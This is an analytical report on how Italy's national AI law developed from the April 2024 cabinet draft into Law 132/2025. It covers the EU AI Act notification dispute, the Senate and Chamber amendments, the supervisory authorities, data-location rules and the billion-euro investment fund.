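# Italy's national AI law: from the April 2024 cabinet draft to Law 132/2025

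## What the Government proposed in April 2024, and how the bill became law

Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is Italy's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets principles for developing and using AI and rules for fields such as health care, work, public offices and the courts. It also names the authorities that supervise AI, amends the criminal code and the copyright law, and authorises the Government to write further rules by decree. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio took the bill to the cabinet on 23 April 2024, and the law came into force on 10 October 2025.

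The Italian Government justified a national AI law by arguing that the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, leaves gaps that only national law can fill. The need for such a law was not obvious, because an EU regulation binds people and firms in every member state directly, without national legislation. The EU chose a regulation because diverging national laws on AI could split the single market.

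### The AI Act as it stood in April 2024

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Dipartimento per il programma di Governo's *Analisi del quadro normativo in materia di Intelligenza artificiale*, a May 2024 guide from an office of the Prime Minister, describes four tiers. The Act bans the uses in the top tier, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety reasons) and, with some exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Before putting a high-risk system, the second tier, on the market, a provider must show that the system meets requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act imposes transparency duties on limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, and no duties on minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters. It also has separate rules for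 general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, but the guide's account of the Act omits them.

The Act leaves some matters to the member states. Each must name the national authorities that will enforce the Act and set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where firms can test new systems for a limited time. States may also add criminal penalties. The Act does not cover systems built only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

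The Italian cabinet drafted its bill to accompany the EU AI Act, whose text it knew but which was not yet law. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament had voted for it on 13 March 2024. The Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, did not approve it until 21 May, according to *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati, 2025), a dossier by the Italian Parliament's research staff.

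### How a bill becomes law in Italy

The Government sends its bill to one of Parliament's two chambers, the Senate or the Chamber of Deputies. Both must pass the same text. If the second chamber changes anything, the bill returns to the first, which debates only the changes and then votes on the whole bill. A bill can also contain a delegation, a clause in which Parliament authorises the Government to make law by legislative decree, within stated criteria and a time limit. The AI law leaves much of its detail to delegations.

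### The April draft

The main record of the April draft is the press release that the Italian cabinet issued after its meeting (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2024). It lists five areas.

The Government proposed a national AI strategy to coordinate the work of public offices, cooperation with private firms and incentives for business, with yearly reports to Parliament. It chose two existing agencies as the national authorities, AgID for digital affairs and ACN for cybersecurity. The main measure to promote AI was an investment of one billion euros in AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing. There were also smaller measures, such as extending a tax break for workers who return to Italy to those who have done AI research.

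On copyright, the Government proposed rules for works that people create with the help of AI. It also proposed that content AI had generated or altered to present false facts as real must carry a mark, such as a watermark with the letters "IA", unless it was plainly satire, art or fiction. The fifth area was criminal law, where the Government proposed heavier sentences for crimes committed using AI and a new offence of spreading deceptive AI-made content.

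The draft contained more than that list. The same press release also describes general principles and rules for particular sectors, which fill the first 16 of 26 articles in the May 2024 bill, the version that went to the Senate. Most of the sector rules allow AI to assist but leave the decision to a person. Doctors still make medical decisions, and judges still interpret the law, weigh the evidence and decide the case. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work, and must tell clients about it in clear language.

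### The Government's reasons

In the press release, the Government said it aimed to restore the balance between the opportunities of new technology and its risks. It called its approach "anthropocentric", or centred on human beings. It promised that the bill would accompany the AI Act in the areas that belong to national law, without overlapping with it.

The Government made its fullest case for the bill in the impact analysis that the Prime Minister's Office sent to Parliament a month later, included in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). The bill's two general goals were to strengthen Italian competitiveness and to guarantee citizens a reliable and responsible use of AI, with human supervision at every stage. The Government said it had followed a "zero option" on everything the AI Act regulates, adding no Italian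 rules. Elsewhere it saw a gap, because Italian statutes had mentioned AI since 2018 but only piecemeal and without principles or remedies to protect citizens. Members of Parliament had noticed the gap too, and had tabled 14 bills on various aspects of AI since the 2022 election.

Parts of the analysis are weak. The Government held no public consultation and relied on a committee of experts, the ministries concerned and a conversation with the Commission's digital department. Its figures on AI use by Italian firms are also inconsistent. The text cites a figure of 5% for 2023 from the statistics office Istat, covering firms with at least ten employees. A table two pages later gives 5% for 2021 and 6.2% for 2023, which the Government called a "positive trend". The Istat figure suggests that the table's columns are swapped, in which case AI use had fallen.

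The analysis also presented the bill as a way to meet the Act's deadlines early. One of these required national supervision to be ready by August 2025, 12 months after the Act entered into force. The Italian law took effect that October.

After the final vote, Alessio Butti, the under-secretary for innovation, told Alfieri in *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali*, an article in the daily *Avvenire*, that the AI Act deals with technical procedures and risk assessment and does not go into ethics in detail. He said the Italian law starts from Italian conditions, such as the country's many small firms, and covers defence and security, which lie outside the EU's powers. His claim about defence is hard to reconcile with the text, because Article 6 excludes the national-security and defence work of the intelligence services, ACN, the armed forces and the police from the law's scope. The article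 still requires these bodies to respect constitutional rights and protect democratic life, and it leaves the rules for the intelligence services and ACN to later regulations. Enrico Borghi, a senator of the small centrist party Italia Viva, objected to this before the final vote.

The European Commission raised formal objections to the bill in a detailed opinion in November 2024, despite the Government's promise that it would not overlap with the AI Act. The Senate's committees later added a clause stating that the law creates no obligations beyond those of the Act.

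### Which risks the Government had in mind

The press release lists three risks: improper use of AI, harmful use and under-use. Under-use, meaning that a country adopts too little AI, is unusual in a text about risk, but it fits a bill whose first goal is competitiveness.

All three concern what people do, or fail to do, with AI. Neither the press release nor the impact analysis mentions loss of control, the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and that they cannot stop it. Neither singles out the most capable models as a source of danger. The Senato della Repubblica document mentions "foundation models", the large models on which other applications run, but as something that digital platforms should help Italian firms and public offices to develop. A reasonable explanation, which the Government gave in neither document, is that the AI Act has its own duties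 for the most powerful general-purpose models, and under the zero option Italy would not legislate in that area.

The official text of the final law is the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). Article 3 calls for human oversight and intervention, and for cybersecurity controls against attempts to alter a system's intended behaviour.

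A few senators did raise the larger worry in the last debate, according to the verbatim record, the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025). Borghi recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to concentrate on the technology's risks. Orfeo Mazzella of the Five Star Movement ended by asking whether people would shape the coming change or AI would dominate the world. On the Government's side, Mariastella Gelmini quoted Stephen Hawking's line that AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. None of them tied their remarks to a particular provision.

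### Seventeen months in Parliament

The cabinet asked both chambers to schedule the bill quickly. It took 17 months from the cabinet meeting to the date on the law.

| Date | Step | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2024 | The cabinet approves the bill | April draft |
| 20 May 2024 | The Government sends it to the Senate as bill no. 1146 | May 2024 bill |
| 20 March 2025 | The Senate passes it with changes | Senate text |
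| 25 June 2025 | The Chamber of Deputies passes it with further changes | Chamber text |
| 17 September 2025 | The Senate gives final approval, 77 to 55 with 2 abstentions | Chamber text, unchanged |
| 25 September 2025 | The Official Gazette publishes it | Law 132/2025 |
| 10 October 2025 | The law comes into force | |

The bill needed a third vote because the Chamber had changed several articles. The most controversial change removed a Senate requirement to keep public-sector AI on servers in Italy. Any new amendment would have sent the bill back to the Chamber, and in September the Senate rejected every amendment and motion that came to a vote. Antonio Nicita of the Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, said that only opposition senators had spoken in the general debate.

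Meloni's Brothers of Italy, the League and Forza Italia declared their support for the bill, and Gelmini spoke in its favour for a smaller centre-right group. The Democratic Party, the Five Star Movement, the Greens and Left Alliance and Italia Viva opposed it, for different reasons. Lorenzo Basso of the Democratic Party objected that the law created crimes because doing so cost nothing, and put no new money into computing power or skills. Luigi Nave of the Five Star Movement objected that it did not ban dismissals by algorithm. Tino Magni of the Greens and Left wanted shorter working hours at the same pay, so that workers would share in the gains. Silvia Fregolent of Italia Viva made the opposite complaint, that Europe regulates what frightens it and forgets the creative side, and she distanced herself from some of the other opposition parties' amendments.

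Speaking for the majority, Andrea De Priamo of Brothers of Italy replied that the Government had put up a billion euros, while its predecessors had put up nothing. He said the law fitted into the European rules without making them more burdensome.

### Work and public offices

The articles on work and on public administration barely changed in the last stages. In the April press release, the work provisions were aims for AI, which should improve working conditions, protect workers' physical and mental health, raise productivity and never discriminate. The Senate text, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), also required an employer, or a client who commissions work, to tell the worker about the use of AI. The Chamber did not change that article, which is now Article 11 of the law.

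The duty applies only "in the cases and in the manner" set out in a provision of a 1997 decree on what employers must tell their staff. That provision already covered automated decision-making and monitoring. Alfieri reported that the trade union confederation CGIL called the article a missed opportunity because it repeats existing duties and creates no new room for collective bargaining. The wording supports the union's criticism, since an employer who complied with the 1997 decree before October 2025 has nothing further to disclose under Article 11.

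Article 12 sets up an observatory on AI at the Ministry of Labour. Its tasks are to define a strategy for AI at work, monitor the effects on the labour market, identify the sectors that AI affects most and promote training for workers and employers. The minister had 90 days from the law's entry into force to appoint its members, who receive neither pay nor expenses. The Chamber changed only the clause on costs, and the observatory must use the ministry's existing staff and funds. Its influence on wider policy is uncertain, because the labour minister has no seat on the separate committee of ministers that the law creates to coordinate publicly funded bodies in the AI field. In September the Democrats proposed an amendment to add the minister, but the Senate rejected it.

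Under Article 14, public offices use AI to work more efficiently, shorten procedures and improve services. People affected by a procedure must be able to find out how the AI works and trace its use. AI may only support decisions, and the official who makes a decision remains solely responsible for it.

In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled that public offices could use automated procedures on two conditions. The algorithm must be open to inspection, including who wrote it, what data it uses and how it ranks priorities, and a judge must be able to review the logic of the result. The Government cited this ruling in its technical notes to the bill, but Article 14 addresses the first condition only briefly and does not mention the second. Nave complained in the Senate that the law gave citizens no means to contest automated decisions. As written, though, Article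 14 is stricter than the ruling in one respect, because it confines AI to a supporting role.

It sets no penalty for breaching these requirements and provides no money to meet them. Offices must train their staff and put safeguards in place with their existing resources. Luigi Spagnolli, a senator from the autonomist group, thought this a serious failing, particularly for local government. The official who signs a decision is solely responsible for it, even if the office could not afford to train that official in how the tool works.

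## How the bill was changed to fit the EU AI Act

The Government sent the bill to the European Commission on 2 August 2024, the day after the AI Act entered into force. An EU directive requires member states to submit certain draft rules before adopting them. In November the Commission objected to many of the bill's main provisions, and the Senate then rewrote or deleted most of them.

### The notification procedure

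Directive (EU) 2015/1535 is meant to stop national rules that would obstruct trade within the EU before they take effect. It applies to draft technical regulations, including product requirements and rules aimed specifically at online services. A state must send any such draft to the Commission immediately, with its reasons for the rules.

Italy's notification is numbered 2024/0438/IT. Agrati's (2025) article on the bill and EU law, *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, identifies two sets of technical rules in the bill. Article 5(1)(d) favoured Italian data centres in public purchasing, and Article 23(1)(b) and (c) required labels on AI-made content.

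The state must wait three months after the Commission receives a draft before adopting it. If the Commission concludes during this standstill that the draft could obstruct free movement in the single market, it issues a detailed opinion, which extends the standstill to four months for rules on online services and to six for most rules on products. The state must also report what it intends to do about the objections, and the Commission comments on the reply. Italy had gone through this process shortly before with a decree on audiovisual media, which it notified on 26 September 2023. It received a detailed opinion on 19 December and replied on 24 January 2024 (European Commission, 2024).

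A state can leave its text unchanged after a detailed opinion, but it then risks infringement proceedings under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in which the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice. Agrati reports that the Commission warned Italy of this risk. The risk remained when the Senate voted in March 2025, although the standstill had ended by then.

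### What the Commission objected to

Accounts of the detailed opinion disagree about its date and scope. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, dates it to 4 November 2024 and says it covers only Articles 5(1)(d) and 23. Burelli's source is an annex to the Chamber's record for 11 November. *AI Legislation*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, dates the opinion to 5 November, gives its reference as C(2024) 7814 and lists many more objections.

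According to the law firm, the Commission asked Italy to refer to the AI Act in the bill and use the Act's definitions. The Commission wanted to limit patients' right to information to the fact that AI is in use. It asked Italy to lift the restrictions on professionals' use of systems that are not high-risk, and to allow AI in the courts as long as it does not harm fundamental rights. It objected that the labelling rule overlapped with the AI Act and went beyond it. It also questioned the term "critical data" in the purchasing rule, the independence of the supervisory authorities and the delegation on penalties.

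The longer list is more convincing. Orlando (2025), in *Sugli inviti rivolti dalla Commissione europea all'Italia di modificare il d.d.l.*, answers three of the Commission's requests, on health care, the professions and the courts. Burelli thought the Commission had not formally challenged the rules on health care and the courts. The directive also lets the Commission send comments, which carry less weight than a detailed opinion, and it sent both on the audiovisual decree. Both accounts may be partly right if it did the same here, with the detailed opinion covering the technical rules and the comments covering the rest.

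Burelli is probably right about the date. The European Commission's *Communication de la Commission* (2024), a standard message about another Italian draft, records that the Commission received that draft on 17 July and that the standstill ended on 18 October. By the same count, the standstill for a draft received on 2 August would end on Sunday 3 November. Monday 4 November was therefore the last working day on which an opinion would have been in time.

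### What the Senate changed

The Senate's committees were still approving amendments on 19 March 2025, the day before the final vote (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). The table compares the two texts, using the final law's article numbers. The Chamber later left all these provisions unchanged.

| Subject | May 2024 bill | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Link to EU law, Article 1(2) | Courts and offices apply the law in line with EU law | They apply it in line with the AI Act, which the article names |
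| Definitions, Article 2 | Italy's own definitions of "AI system" and "AI models" | References to the definitions in the AI Act |
| New obligations, Article 3(5) | No such clause | The law creates no new obligations beyond the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose AI models |
| Patients, Article 7(3) | A right to know about the use of AI, its medical benefits and the logic behind its decisions | A right to know about the use of AI |
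| Professions, Article 13 | The law permits AI only for supporting tasks; professionals must inform clients | The use of AI "is aimed" only at supporting tasks; the duty to inform stays |
| Courts, Article 15 | AI only for organising and simplifying work and for legal research | No closed list; every judicial decision belongs to the judge |
| Labels, old Article 23 | A mandatory "IA" mark on certain AI-made content | Deleted |

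Article 1(2) makes the AI Act the standard for interpreting the whole Italian law. *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, a commentary on the article, attributes this change to a parliamentary amendment and approves of it.

The bill's earlier definition of "AI models" was a more serious problem than its earlier definition of "AI system", which stayed close to the EU's. The "AI models" definition covered models that find recurring patterns in data, can do many distinct tasks and can form part of many applications. This resembles the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model but omits some of its limits, such as the exclusion of models still in research, so the two laws would have used similar words for different sets of models.

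The reference to the AI Act removes that conflict, but Article 2 now defines "AI models" by pointing to Article 3(63) of the Act, which covers only general-purpose models. Oddly, a model that can only read X-rays is therefore not an "AI model" under the Italian law, although a product built on it is an AI system. Burelli, in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, still calls the term ambiguous.

Agrati would have preferred to delete Article 2. She fears that its closing clause, which refers to the AI Act for whatever the Italian law does not expressly cover, could lead readers to apply the Act only where Italian law is silent. But the clause refers only to the Act's definitions, and Article 1(2) supports the opposite reading. Parliament also did what the Commission had asked for on this point.

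The deleted labelling rule covered informational content from broadcasters and streaming services. It required the author or rights holder to show the "IA" mark at the beginning and end, and after each advertising break. Audio needed a spoken announcement or some equivalent. Video-sharing platforms had to let uploaders declare that their videos contained AI-made material.

Article 50 of the AI Act regulates much of the same subject in less detail. The provider of a generator must ensure that its output is detectable as artificial, and whoever uses it to make a deepfake must disclose this. The article does not prescribe particular letters or their position on the screen. Burelli and Agrati both describe the Italian rule as gold-plating, the practice of adding national requirements to EU ones. Burelli also argues that the rule for video platforms, even if it added no burden, impaired the Act's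 direct application by covering what the Act already regulates. This argument rests on the *Variola* judgment of 1973, which implies that states may not re-enact a directly applicable EU regulation as national law.

Agrati considers the deletion the Senate's most significant change. It left the law without a labelling duty of its own when it came into force in October 2025, and Article 50 was not due to apply until August 2026. The law made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes, but until Article 50 applied, viewers would have no mandatory label to help them recognise one.

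Of the changes made to fit the AI Act, the removal of patients' right to an explanation took the most from ordinary people. Article 7(3) of the May 2024 bill entitled patients to be told about the diagnostic and therapeutic benefits of AI and the logic behind its decisions. Burelli argued that this duplicated the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which already requires an explanation when automated processing produces sensitive decisions about health, but the two overlapped only in part. The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions that a machine takes alone, while Article 7(5) of the Italian law leaves every medical decision to a doctor. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI reading of a scan may therefore have no GDPR right to an explanation of how the system works.

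**Courts.** The old article let courts use AI only for a closed list of purposes, whatever the risk. The AI Act classes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk, but does not ban them. Under the new Article 15, a judge may in principle use AI to summarise the evidence, as long as the judge weighs the evidence and makes the decision.

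Individual judges still cannot freely choose their own AI tools. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organising court services and simplifying judicial work. Until the AI Act is fully in operation, the ministry must also authorise any testing or use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting AgID and ACN.

The Senate changed little in the rules for the professions. It replaced "permitted for" with "aimed at", which Agrati finds more permissive, but it kept the word "only" and the requirement that the professional's own intellectual work predominate. A lawyer who lets a chatbot do most of the work would breach either version. The Commission had wanted no such limit on systems that are not high-risk. The professions had been pleased with the bill's attention to them. Confprofessioni's testimony to the Senate, *Audizione Ddl “Intelligenza Artificiale”* (2024), says that theirs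 could be one of the sectors that AI affects most.

### Does the law create new obligations?

Article 3(5) states that the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose AI models beyond those in the AI Act. The wording is the same in the Senate and Chamber texts, which the Senate's print of bill no. 1146-B sets side by side. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as an obligation "for" an AI system.

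Suppose an accountant uses an ordinary chatbot to summarise a client's invoices. The AI Act does not require the accountant to tell the client. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, and although the Act requires its provider to make sure that people who interact with it know it is a machine, the client never interacts with it. Article 13(2) of the Italian law, however, requires the accountant to inform the client about the AI systems used, in clear, simple and exhaustive language.

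Read literally, Article 3(5) excludes the duty in Article 13(2) as a new obligation, because the duty arises only because the accountant uses an AI system. An accountant who did the same job with a spreadsheet would not have to notify the client. The first recital in the AI Act's preamble gives this reading some support, since it rules out national restrictions on the use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises them. But under this reading, Article 13(2) would apply only where the AI Act already required disclosure, so Parliament would have created a duty and cancelled almost all of it in the same law.

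On the other reading, "obligations for AI systems" means duties that come with making, selling or operating the technology, such as testing and documentation. Article 13(2) is then a rule about the accounting profession. Its stated purpose, to secure the trust between professional and client, fits this reading well, as does an argument in Orlando's reply to the Commission. He distinguishes using an AI system, which means running it, from using its output, which means anything a person then does with the result. He argues that the EU has no general power to legislate on the use of outputs. On this view, Italy may regulate an accountant who bases advice on a chatbot's summary.

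Orlando's distinction is hard to apply neatly. Article 13(2) requires information about the systems, and running the chatbot is part of the accountant's work. The AI Act also regulates some uses of outputs, including publishing deepfakes.

Even so, the professional reading is better because it gives both clauses an effect. The Commission's position on health care also supports it. If Hogan Lovells reports the opinion correctly, the Commission asked Italy to narrow rather than abolish the duty to inform patients, so it apparently accepted that a national law may require people to disclose that they use AI. The accountant should therefore tell the client, although Article 13 sets no penalty for failing to do so. On this reading, Article 3(5) protects companies that build chatbots from extra Italian duties much more than it protects the professionals and hospitals that use them.

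The Chamber added a similar limit to Article 16, which authorises the Government to regulate by decree the data and algorithms used to train AI. In areas that the AI Act covers, the decrees may not add obligations to those in the Act. The repetition is useful because Article 3(5) refers only to "this law", and the decrees will be separate laws.

### The charge that the law is superfluous

Burelli (2024), in *Prime brevi considerazioni sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, called the bill inopportune and untimely. By February 2025 she had concluded that its purpose was mainly, if not exclusively, political. She argues that the bill risks breaching EU law where it adds to the AI Act, and that the parts she examined become superfluous where Parliament removes those additions.

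Agrati reached a similar view of the amended bill in July 2025. She argued that national law may only put an EU regulation into operation, and that this bill was too short and general to do so. It mostly set out principles, many of them already in the Act. She expected officials to apply the Italian text first because it was easier to consult, even where it conflicted with EU law, and thought that only litigation would correct them. She also warned that the law could be out of date as soon as it passed, because the Commission had not yet adopted many of the measures that implement the Act.

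The Government's reply was the "zero option" in the impact analysis published by the Senato della Repubblica, under which Italy would not legislate on matters the AI Act regulates. One speaker in the Chamber's committees described the bill as a national source of law that stands alongside the Act (Camera dei deputati, 2025). The labelling rule is hard to reconcile with the zero option because it covered the same subject as Article 50. Parliament deleted the rule, which supports that part of Burelli's criticism.

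The dispute over health care, work and the courts is more evenly balanced. A defender of the law could cite an Advocate General of the Court of Justice, who wrote in a 2024 case about Airbnb that an EU regulation does not block national rules outside its scope. Against this, Burelli argues that the AI Act is horizontal, meaning it applies to AI in every sector except those it expressly excludes, such as defence. But she concedes that the Act leaves states some room and does not harmonise the field completely. If so, a national rule on who signs a judgment or a diagnosis can coexist with EU rules on the software. Orlando's argument about outputs leads to the same conclusion.

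"Superfluous" is also too strong for the law as a whole, and Burelli applies the word only to the parts she examined. The AI Act requires Italy to name its supervisory authorities, and the Italian law's new crimes and copyright changes are not in the AI Act. Burelli's criticism is strongest for the general principles in Article 3, many of which Italian or EU law already guaranteed.

### The Digital Omnibus

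The EU has since amended the AI Act itself to simplify its implementation, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 (Orlando and Zampone, 2026, *Rubrica di aggiornamento dell’OGID*). The Commission had proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (Stringhi, 2025, *(segue) il pacchetto “Digital Ominibus”*). Its proposal centred on delaying the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. For fields such as the courts, the Commission proposed December 2027 as the latest date.

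The Senate's amendments make it easier to keep the Italian law in line with changes to the AI Act. A reference to the Act by number would normally include later amendments, so a new EU definition should take effect in Italy without another vote in the Italian Parliament. With the definitions in the May 2024 bill, Parliament would have had to keep checking for differences from the EU text. The amendments therefore partly address Agrati's warning that the law would age quickly.

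Delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties also prolongs a power that Italy's Parliament meant to be temporary. The Ministry of Justice can authorise AI in the ordinary courts until the Act is fully in operation.

The AI Act will require hospitals to tell emergency patients when they use a high-risk system to decide whom to treat first, but that duty is on hold. Article 7(3) of the Italian law has given Italian patients a right to this information since October 2025. Until the EU duty applies, that right goes beyond what the AI Act requires, and a hospital that wanted to resist it could cite Article 3(5) of the Italian law.

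## Who supervises AI, where public data is kept, and what money is behind the law

Article 20 of the law names the authorities that enforce the AI Act in Italy. The Government assigned most of the enforcement to two of its own agencies, AgID and ACN, and Parliament kept that choice through all three votes. Parliament changed its position on where public offices should keep their data, and it added almost no money.

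### Who does what

AgID is the notifying authority, which means it accredits and monitors the outside bodies that must certify some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. ACN is the market surveillance authority. It inspects AI systems, penalises breaches and acts as Italy's single contact point for the EU. The two agencies jointly run the regulatory sandboxes.

| Authority | Role under Article 20 | Text that introduced it |
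|---|---|---|
| AgID | Accredits and monitors certification bodies; promotes AI | May 2024 bill |
| ACN | Inspects and penalises; promotes AI in cybersecurity | May 2024 bill |
| Garante | Keeps its existing powers over personal data | May 2024 bill |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB (securities markets), IVASS (insurance) | Market surveillance of AI in finance | Senate text |
| AGCOM (communications) | Keeps its existing powers over online platforms | Chamber text |

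The May 2024 bill described the tasks of AgID and ACN but left their formal designation under the AI Act to a later decree. The Senate wrote the designations into the article itself. It also added the three financial supervisors, because the AI Act normally leaves AI in financial services to the authorities that already supervise the sector. The Bank of Italy therefore supervises a bank's credit-scoring system, for example.

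The Chamber added a clause preserving AGCOM's powers as Italy's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The clause gives AGCOM no new role in AI, but it prevents anyone from arguing that ACN has taken over AGCOM's work on platforms. The Senate's print of bill no. 1146-B shows the addition beside the earlier text.

A committee coordinates the authorities. Its members are the heads of AgID and ACN and the head of the digital department in the Prime Minister's Office, and the financial supervisors attend when a matter concerns them. The Garante and AGCOM are not members. In March 2025 four opposition parties each proposed a nearly identical amendment to add two representatives of the regions and local authorities, but the final text does not include these representatives.

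### The dispute over independence

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". AgID and ACN both answer to the Prime Minister, who can dismiss the director of ACN. The European Commission questioned their independence in its detailed opinion. The Garante had offered to supervise AI in March 2024, arguing that it already had the necessary independence and expertise.

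Article 70 of the AI Act requires authorities to use their powers independently, whereas the GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". A government agency could meet the AI Act's standard if ministers stayed out of individual cases, so Article 70 alone does not settle the dispute.

The critics have a stronger argument in Article 74(8) of the Act, which covers high-risk systems in policing, border control, the courts and elections. For these systems, a state must choose a data protection authority or another body with the same guarantees of independence. An agency whose director the Prime Minister can dismiss does not seem to meet that requirement. Article 20 names no other authority for these systems, and it preserves the Garante's existing powers without designating it for this role.

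The agencies' other duties add to the problem. AgID must promote AI development as well as oversee the bodies that certify AI. ACN has representatives on the governing bodies of the venture capital funds that invest in AI companies under the law, so it may have to penalise a company in which one of those funds owns shares. Article 23, which regulates the investments, has no rule for that conflict.

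The Government defended its choice in the technical report on the bill's costs, saying that both agencies already had competent offices and that the new tasks were consistent with their existing ones. This argument concerns capacity and does not answer the objection about independence.

The Senate's March 2025 and September lists of floor amendments contain no proposal for an independent authority, so the full Senate had none to vote on. The closest proposal came from Senator Aurora Floridia, who wanted AgID and ACN to work with the Garante, AGCOM, the competition authority and other independent bodies. The Five Star Movement proposed an unpaid ethics commission of five experts, but it would have sat in the Prime Minister's Office.

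### National security and the police

Parliament widened the national-security exclusion in Article 6 to cover some police work. The May 2024 bill exempted the intelligence services, ACN and the armed forces, but not the police. The Senate extended the exemption to police work that serves national security and targets certain crimes for which Italian law allows undercover operations, including terrorism. The Chamber left this unchanged.

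The law still applies to ordinary policing. A police force that uses AI to plan patrols or look for a burglar must follow the general principles in Article 3, and the Government has a delegated power to write specific rules for police use.

The exemption also reaches some private companies indirectly, because the regulation that will set the rules for the intelligence services covers public and private bodies that work on AI solely for national security. Tino Magni and two colleagues from the Greens and Left proposed banning the use of AI to build or improve offensive weapons, but the article contains no such ban.

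### The server rule

The Senate's committees also put the server rule in Article 6, although it covered far more than defence. It required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, except those used abroad in military operations. The stated aim was to protect the sovereignty and security of citizens' sensitive data. Read literally, the rule would have made a small town with a website chatbot hosted in Frankfurt move it to servers in Italy.

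Senators from both sides tried to narrow the rule before the March vote. Lorenzo Basso and Antonio Nicita of the Democratic Party wanted it to cover only strategic data. They also wanted satellite transmissions of that data to use European or Italian satellites and infrastructure under exclusive national control, which would have excluded American networks such as Starlink. Three Brothers of Italy senators proposed limiting the rule to strategic data connected with national security. The Senate passed the rule without either limit.

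The Chamber then deleted the rule in committee. When the bill returned to the Senate, Basso complained that the majority had first wanted to keep all such data in Italy and now did not require this even for strategic data. Luigi Nave of the Five Star Movement called the reversal contradictory and asked who would now manage the data, according to the minutes of 16 July (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). Butti replied for the Government that every group in the Chamber had supported the deletion and that it made the text clearer and more consistent.

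The rule was already clear, so clarity is a weak reason for deleting it. The opposition itself gave a better one in a motion by Basso, Nave and others, which appears in the Senate's September list of amendments and motions. They wrote that the rule was "fortunately" deleted, because it would have forced suppliers of public AI services to move to Italian clouds, at a cost that could have put many small operators in difficulty. They objected only that the deletion left no exception for public order or security.

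EU law gave another reason to drop the rule. A 2018 regulation prohibits member states from requiring non-personal data to be stored in their own territory unless public security justifies it. Much of the Senate's rule would have been hard to defend on security grounds because it applied to all public AI, whatever data it used. The motion's narrower exception would have been easier to justify.

### The preference for Italian data centres

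Parliament kept but weakened Article 5(1)(d), which concerns the online platforms through which public offices buy goods and services. The May 2024 bill required the State to direct these platforms so that buyers favoured AI suppliers that kept and processed "critical" data in Italian data centres. Under the Senate text, which the Chamber did not change, buyers "can" favour suppliers that do so for "strategic" data.

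Both changes reduce the effect of the provision. Italy's cloud rules for public offices classify data as ordinary, critical or strategic, and data is strategic only if its compromise could affect national security. If Article 5 uses "strategic" in that sense, the preference no longer covers data that matters greatly to health or the economy but not to national security. Even where the preference applies, an office that chooses a supplier with servers in Germany does not breach the article.

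However, the Senate made one part stricter by requiring that a supplier also keep its backup and recovery arrangements in Italian data centres to qualify for the preference.

The new wording probably came from the Senate's committees, since none of the floor amendments to Article 5 contains it. The change from "critical" to "strategic" was most likely a response to the Commission's objection to the term "critical data". The Democrats, the Five Star Movement and Italia Viva each proposed treating data centres elsewhere in the EU like Italian ones, but none of their proposals entered the text.

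### ACN's foreign partners

Article 28 regulates the companies, foundations and consortia that ACN may join with the Prime Minister's authorisation. The Senate text allowed Italian and foreign partners without distinction. The Chamber limited partners to those from Italy and the rest of the EU. Where the national interest justifies it, partners can also come from NATO countries, or from countries outside Europe that have signed an agreement with Italy on developing AI.

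Article 28 excludes Chinese partners unless Italy signs such an agreement with China. Oddly, its literal wording always excludes Swiss companies, because Switzerland is in Europe but belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, whereas ACN could join a consortium with a Japanese company if Japan has the right agreement.

### The new committee of ministers

The Chamber also created a committee under Article 19 to coordinate the publicly funded bodies that work on AI and digital innovation. The Prime Minister or a delegate chairs it. The other members are the ministers for the economy, business, universities and research, health, and public administration, and the Government's delegates for security and for digital innovation.

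The committee can choose to coordinate any national body, public or private, that works in the field and is supervised by the state or receives public money. It also coordinates these bodies' policies on digital training. Butti defended the committee as a way to make better use of foundations in developing AI, particularly with regard to their financial sustainability.

The digital department in the Prime Minister's Office, not the new committee, drafts the national AI strategy in agreement with AgID and ACN, and an existing committee of ministers approves it at least every two years. The final law leaves out the Democrats' proposals for the new committee. They wanted to add the ministers for culture, education and defence, and to have the committee report every year on the state of AI in Italy, after which the Government would have to present an annual AI bill.

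### The billion euros

Article 23 authorises up to one billion euros of investment in companies, through shares or quasi-equity, a type of financing between a share and a loan. CDP Venture Capital, a state-backed investment company, manages the money, which comes from the State's existing venture capital fund.

Small and medium-sized firms with high growth potential can receive investment if they work in AI, cybersecurity or related technologies, including quantum computing and telecommunications. Larger firms qualify if they could become "national technology champions". The May 2024 bill required a company to have its registered office and its operations in Italy. The Senate dropped the registered-office requirement, which opened the scheme to foreign companies that operate in Italy.

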